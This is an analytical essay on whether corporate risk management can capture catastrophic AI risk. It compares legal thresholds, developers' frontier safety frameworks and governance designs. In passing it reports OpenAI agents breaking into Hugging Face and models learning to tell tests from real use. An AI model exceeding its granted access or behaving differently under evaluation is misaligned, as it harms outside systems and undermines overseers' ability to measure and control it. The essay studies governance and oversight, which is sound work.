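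The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk without a numerical threshold for harm. The term roughly means a risk from the most capable general-purpose models that can spread at scale and could either significantly affect the EU's market because of the models' reach or harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A model that undermined elections without killing anyone could qualify. Some researchers use a much higher threshold than any legislator. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, gives several million deaths as an example of a catastrophe.

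| Definition | People | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion of property |
| RAISE Act, December 2025 | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | $1 billion or more |
| RAISE Act, amended March 2026 | As in California | As in California |
| *Frontier Governance Framework* | More than 50 dead | $1 billion of property |
| *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
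| EU systemic risk | No number | No number |
| Chin | Several million dead | Severe disruption of the global order |

The pathogen in the running example would kill enough people to meet every numerical threshold here except Chin's. A cyberattack that shut down hospitals and killed 60 people would count as a catastrophe under California's definition but not under the *Preparedness Framework*.

Both states' laws exclude falls in share value from the damage that counts toward a catastrophe. If a disaster wiped out Anthropic's entire market value of $1.3 trillion and did no other damage, it wouldn't be a catastrophe under either law, though the company's own risk register would rate it as about the worst thing that could happen. An incident that killed 51 people outside the company and cost Anthropic nothing could be a catastrophe under the law but not appear in the register.

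None of these definitions has a higher level for larger disasters, so 51 deaths and human extinction both count as catastrophic under California's. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* named existential risk, but only as one kind of catastrophic risk. The lack of a higher level matters little in a statute, where the definition determines which duties apply, but it matters more in a system used to choose between dangers.

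### Listing, ranking, budgeting and stopping

A company could "represent" a catastrophe in four senses. It could list the catastrophe in its risk register, rank it against other risks, use that risk to set budgets or capital, or block a decision such as a release because of it. Doing one of these doesn't commit the company to the others.

A company can easily list AI catastrophe as a risk, as Anthropic did when it included existential risk in its prospectus. But even a careful list can be wrong about who would be harmed. Chin sorts AI risks by whether the harm spreads beyond the people involved in the activity, and labels chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks "internalized", meaning that it mostly doesn't. That label doesn't seem to fit a pandemic, which would harm many people who had no part in the activity.

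Ranking is where ordinary scales do badly, since multiplied scores can put an accident that kills ten thousand people level with isolated staff dissatisfaction.

OpenAI provides recent examples of both budgeting and stopping. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring of models requires about 20% extra computing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company paused internal training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. A model now has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and from there to customers. These measures came from OpenAI's safety policies, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. They show that a danger to outsiders can change a developer's spending and delay its products, but they do not show that a general risk register would have had the same effect.

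### The argument that it can't be done

There is a short argument that ERM cannot represent the worst catastrophes:

1. ERM values an outcome by what it costs the company.
2. That cost stops growing once the company is destroyed.
3. Catastrophes differ from each other mainly beyond that point.
4. So ERM can't tell an accident that bankrupts the company from human extinction.

Consider three events, any of which would destroy the developer in the running example, which is worth $20 billion. The probabilities are invented.

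| Event | Chance | Expected deaths | Developer's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lawsuit bankrupts the developer | 1 in 100 | 0 | $200 million |
| The pathogen kills 100,000 people | 1 in 10,000 | 10 | $2 million |
| Everyone dies | 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | $20,000 |

The developer values each of the three outcomes at $20 billion, so it ranks them by probability alone. That ranking is the reverse of how they would rank by lives at stake.

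### Does ERM have to measure by firm loss?

COSO's enterprise risk management (ERM) framework lets a board adopt "cause no mass deaths" as an objective, and ISO/IEC 42001 requires companies to consider consequences for society. Companies can therefore include harm to society in ERM, although they usually don't.

But adding an objective isn't enough to avoid the conclusion, because the objective "cause no mass deaths" fails in the same way whether a thousand people die or eight billion. The developer also has to account for the number of deaths, for example by valuing each life at $1 million and comparing the total with its revenue. Extinction would then cost at least $8,000 trillion, and a 1-in-a-million chance of it would have an expected cost of at least $8 billion, more than the $3 billion the release brings in.

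A company that did this would be making business decisions using something close to a government's cost-benefit analysis. COSO's framework permits that, but few shareholders would expect it.

### Does the loss really stop growing?

The people who run a company have more to lose than the company does, since a founder can start again after a bankruptcy but not after dying in a pandemic. This probably makes executives more careful, but it is a private motive, and the method for scoring risks to the enterprise doesn't include it.

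A more technical objection is that the company doesn't need to measure anything beyond its own destruction if it treats destruction as intolerable. Banks do something similar. The Basel Committee's more advanced credit risk formulas are designed to require enough capital to cover a bank's losses in 999 years out of 1,000.

Suppose the developer adopts that standard and keeps its chance of ruin below 1 in 1,000 a year. With one release a year, the pathogen risk takes only a tenth of that allowance. The standard is prudent for ordinary bankruptcies, which mostly hurt people who chose to invest or lend. Applied to extinction, it would allow eight million expected deaths a year. To set a suitable limit, the company would have to know which kind of ruin it faced, and firm loss doesn't distinguish between them.

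### Do catastrophes differ mainly beyond that point?

Whether a company's risk framework can represent an AI catastrophe depends on how rich the company is. California's $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe is less than 0.1% of Anthropic's market value, so a catastrophe a hundred times larger could in principle cost Anthropic more than one that just meets the threshold.

Suppose that accidents that kill ten times as many people happen a tenth as often. Each tenfold range of death tolls then contributes the same number of expected deaths, and there are eight such ranges between 80 deaths and eight billion. At $1 million per life, an accident that kills 20,000 people would wipe out the entire value of the $20 billion developer. About 70% of expected deaths come from accidents larger than that. Wiping out Anthropic's value would take an accident that kills 1.3 million people, and larger accidents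 account for just under half of expected deaths.

So the premise is weaker for a very valuable company, at least if courts would make it pay in full. Nobody knows the true curve, so the share beyond the limit could be much higher or lower.

Counting only the people now alive may also understate the difference. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that a war that killed everyone would be far worse than one that killed 99% of people, because it would also prevent all future generations. If he is right, almost all of the harm at stake lies beyond the level that would bankrupt any company. Philosophers who give no weight to people who will never exist reject his argument, but extinction would still kill 80,000 times as many people as the pathogen.

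### How far the conclusion reaches

The conclusion doesn't apply to listing risks. A risk register contains words as well as numbers, so a manager can write "everyone dies" in one row and "we lose the lawsuit" in another. Scenarios like those Luttenton and colleagues recommend would let a board see the difference.

The argument holds for ranking and budgeting risks whenever the company measures them by its own losses. A developer that spends up to its expected loss would pay at most $20,000 to remove a 1-in-a-million chance of human extinction.

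A company's risk framework can stop a dangerous release only in some cases. If the release earns $800 million in profit, the developer's own expected loss would outweigh that profit only if the chance of the pandemic were above 4%, and at 4% the expected death toll is 4,000. A board can refuse at a much lower probability, but it would then be applying a limit that isn't based on the firm's losses.

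It is therefore too strong to say that ERM itself cannot represent an AI catastrophe. A company can drop the measure and keep the registers, meetings and named risk owners. It would then have to decide what to replace the measure with, and whether it has the right to make that decision.

### Accepting a risk on behalf of strangers

Directors may accept a 1% chance of bankruptcy because the people whose money is at risk agreed to it, whereas the pathogen's victims did not agree to any risk. Shareholders chose to invest, they can sell, and in most companies they elect the board. Lenders charge more to lend to a risky company.

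Even if a developer measured the risk accurately and counted every death at full value, it would still need a justification for deciding that the public should run that risk. Similarly, a surgeon who knows the exact risk of an operation still needs the patient's permission.

It can't be everyone's consent. Anyone who drives a car exposes pedestrians to some danger, and if every pedestrian had a veto, nobody could drive. The pathogen could reach eight billion people, so at least one person is certain to refuse.

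Hansson, who devised the ethical risk analysis, looked for an alternative in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). He starts from the presumption that each person has a right not to be exposed to risk. Others may override this right if the exposure is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving roughly meets this condition, because most people endanger others a little and also benefit from the roads.

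The release might pass. It gives each person a 1-in-800-million chance of dying in the pandemic. If the model helps scientists find the treatment that saves 1,000 lives, and everyone has equal access to it, each person's chance of being saved is 1 in 8 million, a hundred times their chance of dying in the pandemic.

But if the treatment is sold only in rich countries, a farmer in a poor country carries the same risk as everyone else and gets nothing for it. Unlike a driver, who also puts other drivers at risk, she can't impose a comparable risk on the developer. Whether the exposure is fair to her depends on drug prices and health systems, over which the developer's board has little control.

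Hansson's criterion is also vague, because reasonable people will disagree about what is equitable. A board with $3 billion of revenue at stake is a poor judge of whether its own decision is equitable.

### Who proposes which limits

In most other dangerous industries, governments decide how much risk is acceptable and companies must show that they meet the limit. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, found this arrangement to be common across nuclear energy, food, drugs and aviation. American nuclear operators, for example, must keep the chance of reactor failure below 1 in 10,000 per reactor each year, and the chance of a large radioactive release below 1 in a million. France's limit for reactor failure is ten times lower.

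The United States has about 95 power reactors. If each were exactly at the limit, the chance of a large release somewhere in the country would be about 1 in 10,500 each year. In the running example, the developer takes about the same chance of a pandemic with one product.

Behrens and Özcan contrast this with AI, where developers mostly govern themselves by watching for loosely defined conditions and then perhaps taking loosely defined action. California and New York have since passed laws, but both let developers decide how much risk is acceptable.

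Several proposals would change that, though they differ on who should choose:

- Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), recommend that companies first set limits on risk and then use them to derive limits on capability. A company might decide to accept at most a 1-in-a-million yearly chance of 1,000 deaths, and conclude that it mustn't release a model that can guide a novice through making a known pathogen without strong safeguards. They consider regulators the best people to set the risk limits eventually, as Campos and colleagues do.
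- Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggested in 2025 that companies calculate the chance of losing control of a highly advanced AI before they build it. He calls this number the Compton constant, after the physicist Arthur Compton, who reportedly accepted the first nuclear test once he heard that the chance of igniting the atmosphere was below about one in three million. (Nobody asked the rest of the world about that figure.)
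- OpenAI called on 30 November 2026 for limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026). Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold, beginning with proof that they can monitor the system.

Under voluntary limits, a cautious company loses business to a reckless one. OpenAI's proposal addresses this weakness, but it asks the leading developers to set the common standards, so the public has no say over the risk. The public also has no say under OpenAI's existing *Frontier Governance Framework*. The company won't deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and it records why it finds the risk acceptable, but it gives no number.

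A government has a better claim than a board to decide for its own citizens. It has no obvious claim to decide for foreigners, and Californians are about half a percent of the people a pandemic could reach. The lack of a claim over foreigners matters less when a government forbids a dangerous release, because the ban doesn't expose anyone to the pathogen. Foreigners might go without a medicine as a result, which is a real harm, but most people think it takes more authority to endanger a stranger than to withhold a product from them.

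### When nobody knows the probability

Every limit on risk requires some idea of the probability, and critics object that nobody has one for AI catastrophe. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can estimate the probability of car accidents from past accidents, and astronomers can estimate that of asteroid impacts from physics. Forecasters of extinction from AI have no past cases and no accepted theory, so they have to rely on their own judgment.

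The evidence on lesser catastrophes is better but still limited. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that evidence on AI's risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. They add that models have become better at telling tests from real use, so testers could miss dangerous capabilities. Missing them would make the estimates too low.

If the objection is right, it counts not only against ERM but also against a regulator's limit on mass deaths, the Federal Reserve's equal-harm formula and a judge's test for negligence, which all need a probability too. Capability limits don't state a probability, but whoever sets them has to judge which abilities are dangerous enough to matter, and that judgment implies a rough one.

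A rough estimate can also be enough to make a decision. Suppose the developer can't tell whether the chance of the pandemic is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. Under a limit of one in a million, it has to hold the model back in either case. If it counts only its own losses, it expects to lose between $200,000 and $20 million, which is less than the $800 million of profit, so it releases the model in either case. The two methods lead to different decisions because they value the deaths differently, and a more precise estimate within that range wouldn't change either decision.

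Uncertainty also does not justify recording a low probability. If the developer thinks both estimates are equally plausible, their average is about 1 in 2,000, which is much closer to the higher estimate.

Uncertainty matters more when the plausible range of probabilities includes the limit, say from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 million. In nuclear power, the operator bears the consequences of that uncertainty, because it must demonstrate safety to get a license. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a similar approach to capabilities, in which the company has treated a model as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. In an ordinary risk register, a manager with no evidence that an event is likely will tend to rate it "rare", which leaves the people exposed to the event to bear the consequences.

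## One risk framework or a separate one for catastrophic AI risk

Developers of the most capable AI models mostly handle catastrophic risk through a frontier safety framework rather than leaving it to a general risk register. Such a framework is a published policy that ties dangerous model capabilities to safeguards and to decisions on training and release. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, lists twelve of these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. A company could make its framework part of its ERM system, keep the two separate, or share only some parts.

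### From a capability to a decision

A frontier safety framework starts from what a model can do, whereas ERM starts from what could hinder the company. The developer first works out how a model could lead to mass harm, for instance by helping an amateur make a pathogen. It then sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which that danger becomes serious, and tests new models against it. A model that reaches the threshold needs stronger safeguards, such as filters that block questions about pathogens or better protection against theft. If the developer can't provide them, it is supposed to hold the model back.

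Campos and colleagues point out that the acceptable risk, the model's capability and the strength of the safeguards depend on each other, so that fixing any two determines the third. A simple formula shows why. Let *n* be the number of people a year who seriously try to make a pathogen with the model, *s* the chance that each would succeed with its full help, and *b* the share of attempts that the safeguards stop:

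$$\text{yearly chance of a pandemic} \approx n \times s \times (1 - b)$$

Suppose ten people try to start a pandemic each year and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of success. Without safeguards, the chance of a pandemic in a given year is about 1 in 100. Safeguards that stop 99% of attempts reduce it to 1 in 10,000, the figure in the running example. To meet a limit of one in a million, they would have to stop 99.99%. If the next model raises each person's chance to 1 in 100, the safeguards would have to stop 99.999%.

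Campos and colleagues add that developers have few safeguards against the gravest risks, so in practice the model's capability is the main thing they can vary. If a developer can stop at most 99% of attempts, it can meet the limit only if the model is weak enough that the risk without safeguards is at most 1 in 10,000.

The formula doesn't include revenue, fines or share price, so it gives the same answer for a company worth $20 billion as for one worth $1.3 trillion. But it requires a limit on risk, which most frameworks don't state.

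### What the leading developers require

The 8 July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it significantly helps people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make a known kind of weapon. It reaches the higher one if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new kind. The other two concern AI systems that could sabotage the work people trust them with, and systems that automate or dramatically speed up research.

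At each threshold, Anthropic recommends that a developer make "a strong argument" that the model won't lead to the catastrophe in question. Anthropic used to list the required controls in advance but found this too rigid. It publishes a risk report every three to six months, assessing the danger that remains after safeguards and explaining whether the benefits to the world justify it. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report, decide what to do, and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

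Anthropic therefore measures harm to the world, but it weighs that harm against benefits instead of setting a limit, so the release in the running example could pass.

OpenAI tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself, and has two thresholds for each. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and a model at the "Critical" level needs them during development too. Astra was the first model to reach "Critical", in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, that rating means Astra can, with the right tools, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

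OpenAI acted on the threshold before it was sure that Astra had crossed it. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that after the company decided on 7 August that Astra might be at that level, it required monitoring whenever the model used tools. Many Astra workloads stayed paused until staff could move them to more secure systems. If the monitoring raises a top-priority alert and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Staff therefore have to show that it is safe to continue, which an ordinary risk register rarely requires.

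Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is built on Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose severe risks without extra safeguards. In April the company added a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that a model at this tier triggers an assessment and proportionate safeguards. The same update raised the security standard for misuse risks to cover insiders and well-funded groups that don't work for a government. Google DeepMind (2025) also describes making "explicit determinations of risk acceptability", which in effect means the company decides what risk others should bear.

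### Frameworks closer to ordinary corporate risk management

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) tracks similar capabilities but places the process under the company's existing corporate governance, including internal audit and board oversight. This is probably the clearest example of partial integration among the large developers.

NVIDIA's *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* is more like a severity scale. The company rates an AI system from 1 to 5 by its capability, use and degree of autonomy, and systems with higher ratings need approval from someone more senior. The leader of the business unit approves systems at level 4, and an independent committee approves those at level 5. So the manager who accepts a level 4 risk on behalf of outsiders is also responsible for the unit's results.

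Cohere sells language models to businesses, and its framework mainly covers risks that arise from how those customers will use them, such as insecure code and discriminatory outputs. This is sensible for many of its products, but a company that starts from its customers' uses can easily overlook harm to people who aren't its customers, such as deaths in a pandemic.

### How much the frameworks commit companies to

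In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (December 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, they recorded a score, quotations, their reasoning and suggestions for improvement.

Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the highest score among the twelve on each criterion would score 54% overall.

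| Area | Median | Score from matching the best on each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

No company reached 25% on defining its risk tolerance. Many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable criteria. A framework can therefore include a precise test for whether a model helps with virology without specifying how large a chance of mass death the company would accept.

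Most companies also scored close to zero on looking for unknown risks, because they test for dangers they have already listed. Campos and colleagues point out, for example, that developers might test what a model learned about biology during training, then discover that its ability to read very long documents lets it help with biology it learns from a user's files. They recommend giving testers time and access to look for dangers outside any fixed category.

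These scores measure what companies wrote down, and a company may do more or less than it promises. Stelling and colleagues also checked whether commitments were present rather than how good they were. They work or worked for SaferAI, the organization behind the benchmark by Campos and colleagues, and the two papers share several authors. A developer could fairly object that SaferAI graded everyone against its own ideal. But a reader can check the finding on risk tolerance without accepting the scoring system, by looking for a number in the frameworks.

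Bengio and colleagues reach a similar judgment in the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*. They describe the spread of these frameworks as progress, but note that most AI risk management remains voluntary and that there is little evidence of how well the frameworks work in practice.

### The case for one system

The low governance scores are the best argument for integration, because ordinary companies already know how to do governance. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal audit. The median score for having a senior executive responsible for risk was also zero. Anthropic scored 75% on this, and Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 scored 25% each. A large listed company usually has auditors and a board committee that they report to, and could have both check its safety framework.

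Malcolm Murray, who worked on both SaferAI papers, makes a similar argument in AI Frontiers. He complains that AI developers have renamed familiar techniques instead of learning from the fields that invented them. He writes that banks assign each type of risk to one person, and that these risk owners meet regularly as a committee to discuss new threats. He also recommends combining internal auditors, who know the company, with independent external ones, as ERM does, because one group may find a weakness the other misses.

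Campos and colleagues divide the work in much the same way. Each risk has one person responsible for it, the board oversees senior managers, and an independent audit function can challenge decisions without worrying about what coworkers think.

Two separate systems can also leave some risks uncovered. OpenAI acknowledges that before the summer of 2026 its monitoring concentrated on frontier training and internal use of its best models, which it considered the most dangerous activities, and didn't cover every run in which a model used tools. An agent that can reach the internet from a test environment is both a catastrophic risk and an ordinary computer security problem. If the safety team and the security team keep different lists, each may assume the other is dealing with it. A single register would give the problem one owner, though it wouldn't guarantee that someone noticed it.

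A company may also treat the risks a separate team handles as less important, as sustainability specialists found. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Whoever is right, having its own policy doesn't make a safety team independent if it depends on the company's leaders for its staff and budget.

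### The case for keeping them apart

Under a shared budget, efforts to prevent rare catastrophes compete for money with efforts to prevent ordinary losses. Suppose the developer in the running example has $50 million left to spend on reducing risk. It could buy software that prevents $80 million of payment fraud, or safeguards that raise the share of attempts to make a pathogen that it stops from 99% to 99.9%. The safeguards would cut the chance of a pandemic from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, saving nine lives on average. But they would reduce the developer's own expected loss by only $1.8 million, so a manager who ranks spending by the company losses it prevents will buy the fraud software.

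The same thing can happen when the board considers the release. Once the pathogen is one row among many, someone will compare it with $3 billion of revenue, and the board can accept it as part of the company's risk appetite. On a COSO-style scale, it might not even rank near the top. Under a separate framework, the pathogen is left out of that comparison and is assessed by people who know some biology.

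A separate framework also makes it easier for outsiders to notice when a company weakens its standards. They can compare two versions of a published safety policy, but they rarely see a risk register. Stelling and colleagues found several revisions that made commitments weaker or vaguer without clear justification, and they could find them only because the earlier versions were public.

Advocates of established risk management could accept nearly all of this. Campos and colleagues want developers to work to a limit on harm to society, as in aviation and nuclear power, rather than measure catastrophe by the firm's losses. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, borrows from the same industries. The company wants structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and hopes to work toward full safety cases, which are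 evidence-based arguments that a system's risk is acceptable. A developer can use all of these methods without adopting COSO's definition of risk.

### Shared auditors and a separate limit

This suggests a middle design, in which the company runs one system of owners, reports and audits but measures catastrophic harm separately and gives it a limit that the board's appetite can't override. Two rows of the developer's register might then look like this:

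| | Payment fraud | Misuse of the model to make a pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Finance director | Head of safeguards |
| Measure | Expected loss to the company | Chance and number of deaths among outsiders |
| Current estimate | $80 million | 1-in-10,000 chance of 100,000 deaths |
| Limit | Whatever the board's appetite allows | At most a one-in-a-million chance of 1,000 deaths |
| Who may accept a risk above the limit | The board | Nobody in the company |
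| What auditors check | Controls and accounts | Tests, safeguards, the estimate and whether the company obeyed the limit |

The board still discusses both rows and pays for the work. If safeguards would bring the pathogen risk within its limit, the board must either pay for them or give up the release. It can no longer accept that risk on the grounds that fraud is more expensive.

The estimate is the weak point, because managers who can't change the limit have a reason to change the number they compare with it. Raising the assumed share of blocked attempts from 99% to 99.99% would lower the estimate in the running example to one in a million without making anyone safer. So the auditors must be able to test the safeguards themselves, or hire people who can. An outside laboratory that depends on the developer for work may be too lenient.

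Anthropic's rules for external reviewers partly address this. A reviewing organization may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its success should not depend entirely on work from Anthropic and similar companies. Reviewers see a nearly unredacted risk report and can publish their disagreements. But the policy requires a full review only when the report covers a model capable enough to automate AI research and its public version omits important information, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for a review. A third party also checks once a year whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

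The limit is just as hard to protect, because a board that adopts one voluntarily can also repeal it. Someone outside management has to be able to block the repeal. A regulator could do this, as could a body like Anthropic's trust if it had a veto. At present, Anthropic's board consults the trust before approving changes to the policy but doesn't need its consent.

### When Anthropic tied pausing to its lead

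A separate framework is meant to keep commercial pressure out of safety decisions. Anthropic's revision of its framework on 24 February 2026 is the best test so far of whether it does.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, the company could deploy a model that crossed a threshold only after putting the required safeguards in place. Anthropic described this as a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, and it applied whatever other developers did. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its promises to delay now depend on competitors:

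| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models can make strong arguments for their safety | Delay until it matches or exceeds their efforts to reduce risk |
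| Competitors are close behind and some are careless | No promise to delay, though it may still pause |

"Highly capable" here means able to automate AI research or dramatically accelerate AI progress. A model that helps with pathogens but can't do either of these things wouldn't trigger either promise to delay. Anthropic says it will instead keep its safeguards against biological misuse at least as strong as they are now.

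Anthropic (2026) attributed the change to lessons from more than two years of using the policy. Its main reason was a collective action problem, in which each developer's caution achieves little unless others are cautious too. It argued that if it paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

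The argument is correct under some conditions. Suppose that when one developer withdraws a model, a share *m* of the people who would have misused it switch to a rival's, where each is *r* times as likely to succeed. Withdrawing the model increases the danger from these people only if

$$m \times r > 1$$

If 80% of them switch and the rival's safeguards are half as good (*r* = 2), the danger rises by 60%. If no rival has a model that can help them, *r* is close to zero and withdrawing the model removes nearly all the danger. This fits Anthropic's promise to delay when it is clearly ahead.

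The formula leaves out Anthropic's longer-term argument that a safety-minded developer must stay near the frontier to influence research and policy. This could be true, but it is hard to test, and a company that wanted to earn more money would also have reason to stay near the frontier.

Critics saw the revision as a retreat. Transformer's headline was *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026), and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen an early draft, told Time that he worried about danger growing gradually without any single moment that sets off an alarm. Stelling and colleagues had warned in 2025 that measuring risk against competitors could let standards decline across the industry.

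The new policy has some protection against this. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on an argument about what competitors are doing, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the risk report. Anthropic must also say when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. In April it clarified that it might pause even where it had not promised to.

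Other developers have similar exceptions. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk doesn't increase. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical blog post, finds the 2025 version clearer than the previous one. But it concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI doesn't specify how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

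So separation hasn't kept competition out of these decisions. After Anthropic revised its policy, its risk reports still concerned danger to the world, not to the company. But the revision changed the promise to stop, and the people who changed it also run the business. Making the policy part of ERM wouldn't have prevented this either. OpenAI did accept "great cost and delays" in 2026, but only after a public accident, so its reputation may have mattered as much as its framework.

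### What laws and the White House accord require

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework. It must describe how they assess catastrophic risk, including from models they use only internally, as well as their internal governance and their use of outside assessors. Developers must also give employees an anonymous way to report dangers and inform their directors of these reports every quarter. An earlier draft would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though what counts as a violation is unclear. The release in the running example would bring in 3,000 times the maximum fine for one violation.

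The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to the middle design. Signing is voluntary, but it gives developers a way to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. For the most capable models, a company that signs must divide responsibility among managers who own the risks, a central function that supports and monitors them, an assurance function such as internal audit, and an independent body that oversees the whole. This structure closely resembles the three lines model that companies use in ERM. The company must also assess harm to the public, set criteria in advance for which risks are acceptable, and proceed only if the model meets them. The European AI Office can challenge the company's reasoning, but the code sets no maximum chance of mass death.

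In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised to set up internal controls and a board committee and to use an external auditor, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). If the companies keep the promise, they will fill some of the gaps that Stelling and colleagues found. But the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

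Developers now also write separate documents for regulators, such as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI (2026) explains that the older *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation of its approach and includes internal practices that go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy* voluntary and addresses statutory requirements elsewhere. If a company makes its most demanding promise only in the voluntary document, it might therefore break that promise without violating the framework that California can enforce.
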